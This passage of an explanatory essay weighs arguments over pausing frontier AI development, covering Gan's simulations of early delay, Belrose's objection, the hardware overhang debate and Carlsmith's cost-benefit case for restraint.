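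Early delay helps much more in Gan's simulations. A one-year pause by both countries at the start of the dangerous period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, even though they go at full speed afterwards. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), describes a purer form of early delay, in which a company first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. This can keep the risk below a ceiling and still meet a deadline if safety research is productive enough, but Gan treats that productivity as unknown.

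The results for the pause depend on the assumption that a month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge whether the models are weak or strong, which critics of caps reject. In 2023, Nora Belrose objected that a pause would leave researchers with only weak models to study. If most of what they need to learn shows up only in stronger models, the pause adds little knowledge, and full-speed development afterward is about as dangerous as it would have been without a pause.

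*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, argues that racing ahead does not solve the overhang problem, because using all available chips now would not guarantee gradual change. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might soon find algorithms that let a thousand copies run on the same hardware. The page also notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then set out to build far more computing hardware, which would add to any overhang. This reflects more on Altman's consistency than on the argument. The point about algorithms is more relevant, because it means that steady growth in compute would not ensure a steady rise in capability.

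Carlsmith accepts that safety researchers need capable systems but still favours restraint. If an idealised pause postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence, about 0.75 percent of people will die each year in the meantime, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of other existential catastrophes at about 0.1 percent. A year of delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would easily achieve that, since researchers would make the easiest safety gains first, but is much less sure about decades.

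For this to work, researchers would have to keep studying actual AI systems during the pause and use AI for part of the work. Carlsmith makes such research the main purpose of restraint. The research would also produce better methods for building capable models, so a pause that is good for safety research would still add to the algorithmic overhang. Any secret project that learned of those methods could use them before the pause ended.
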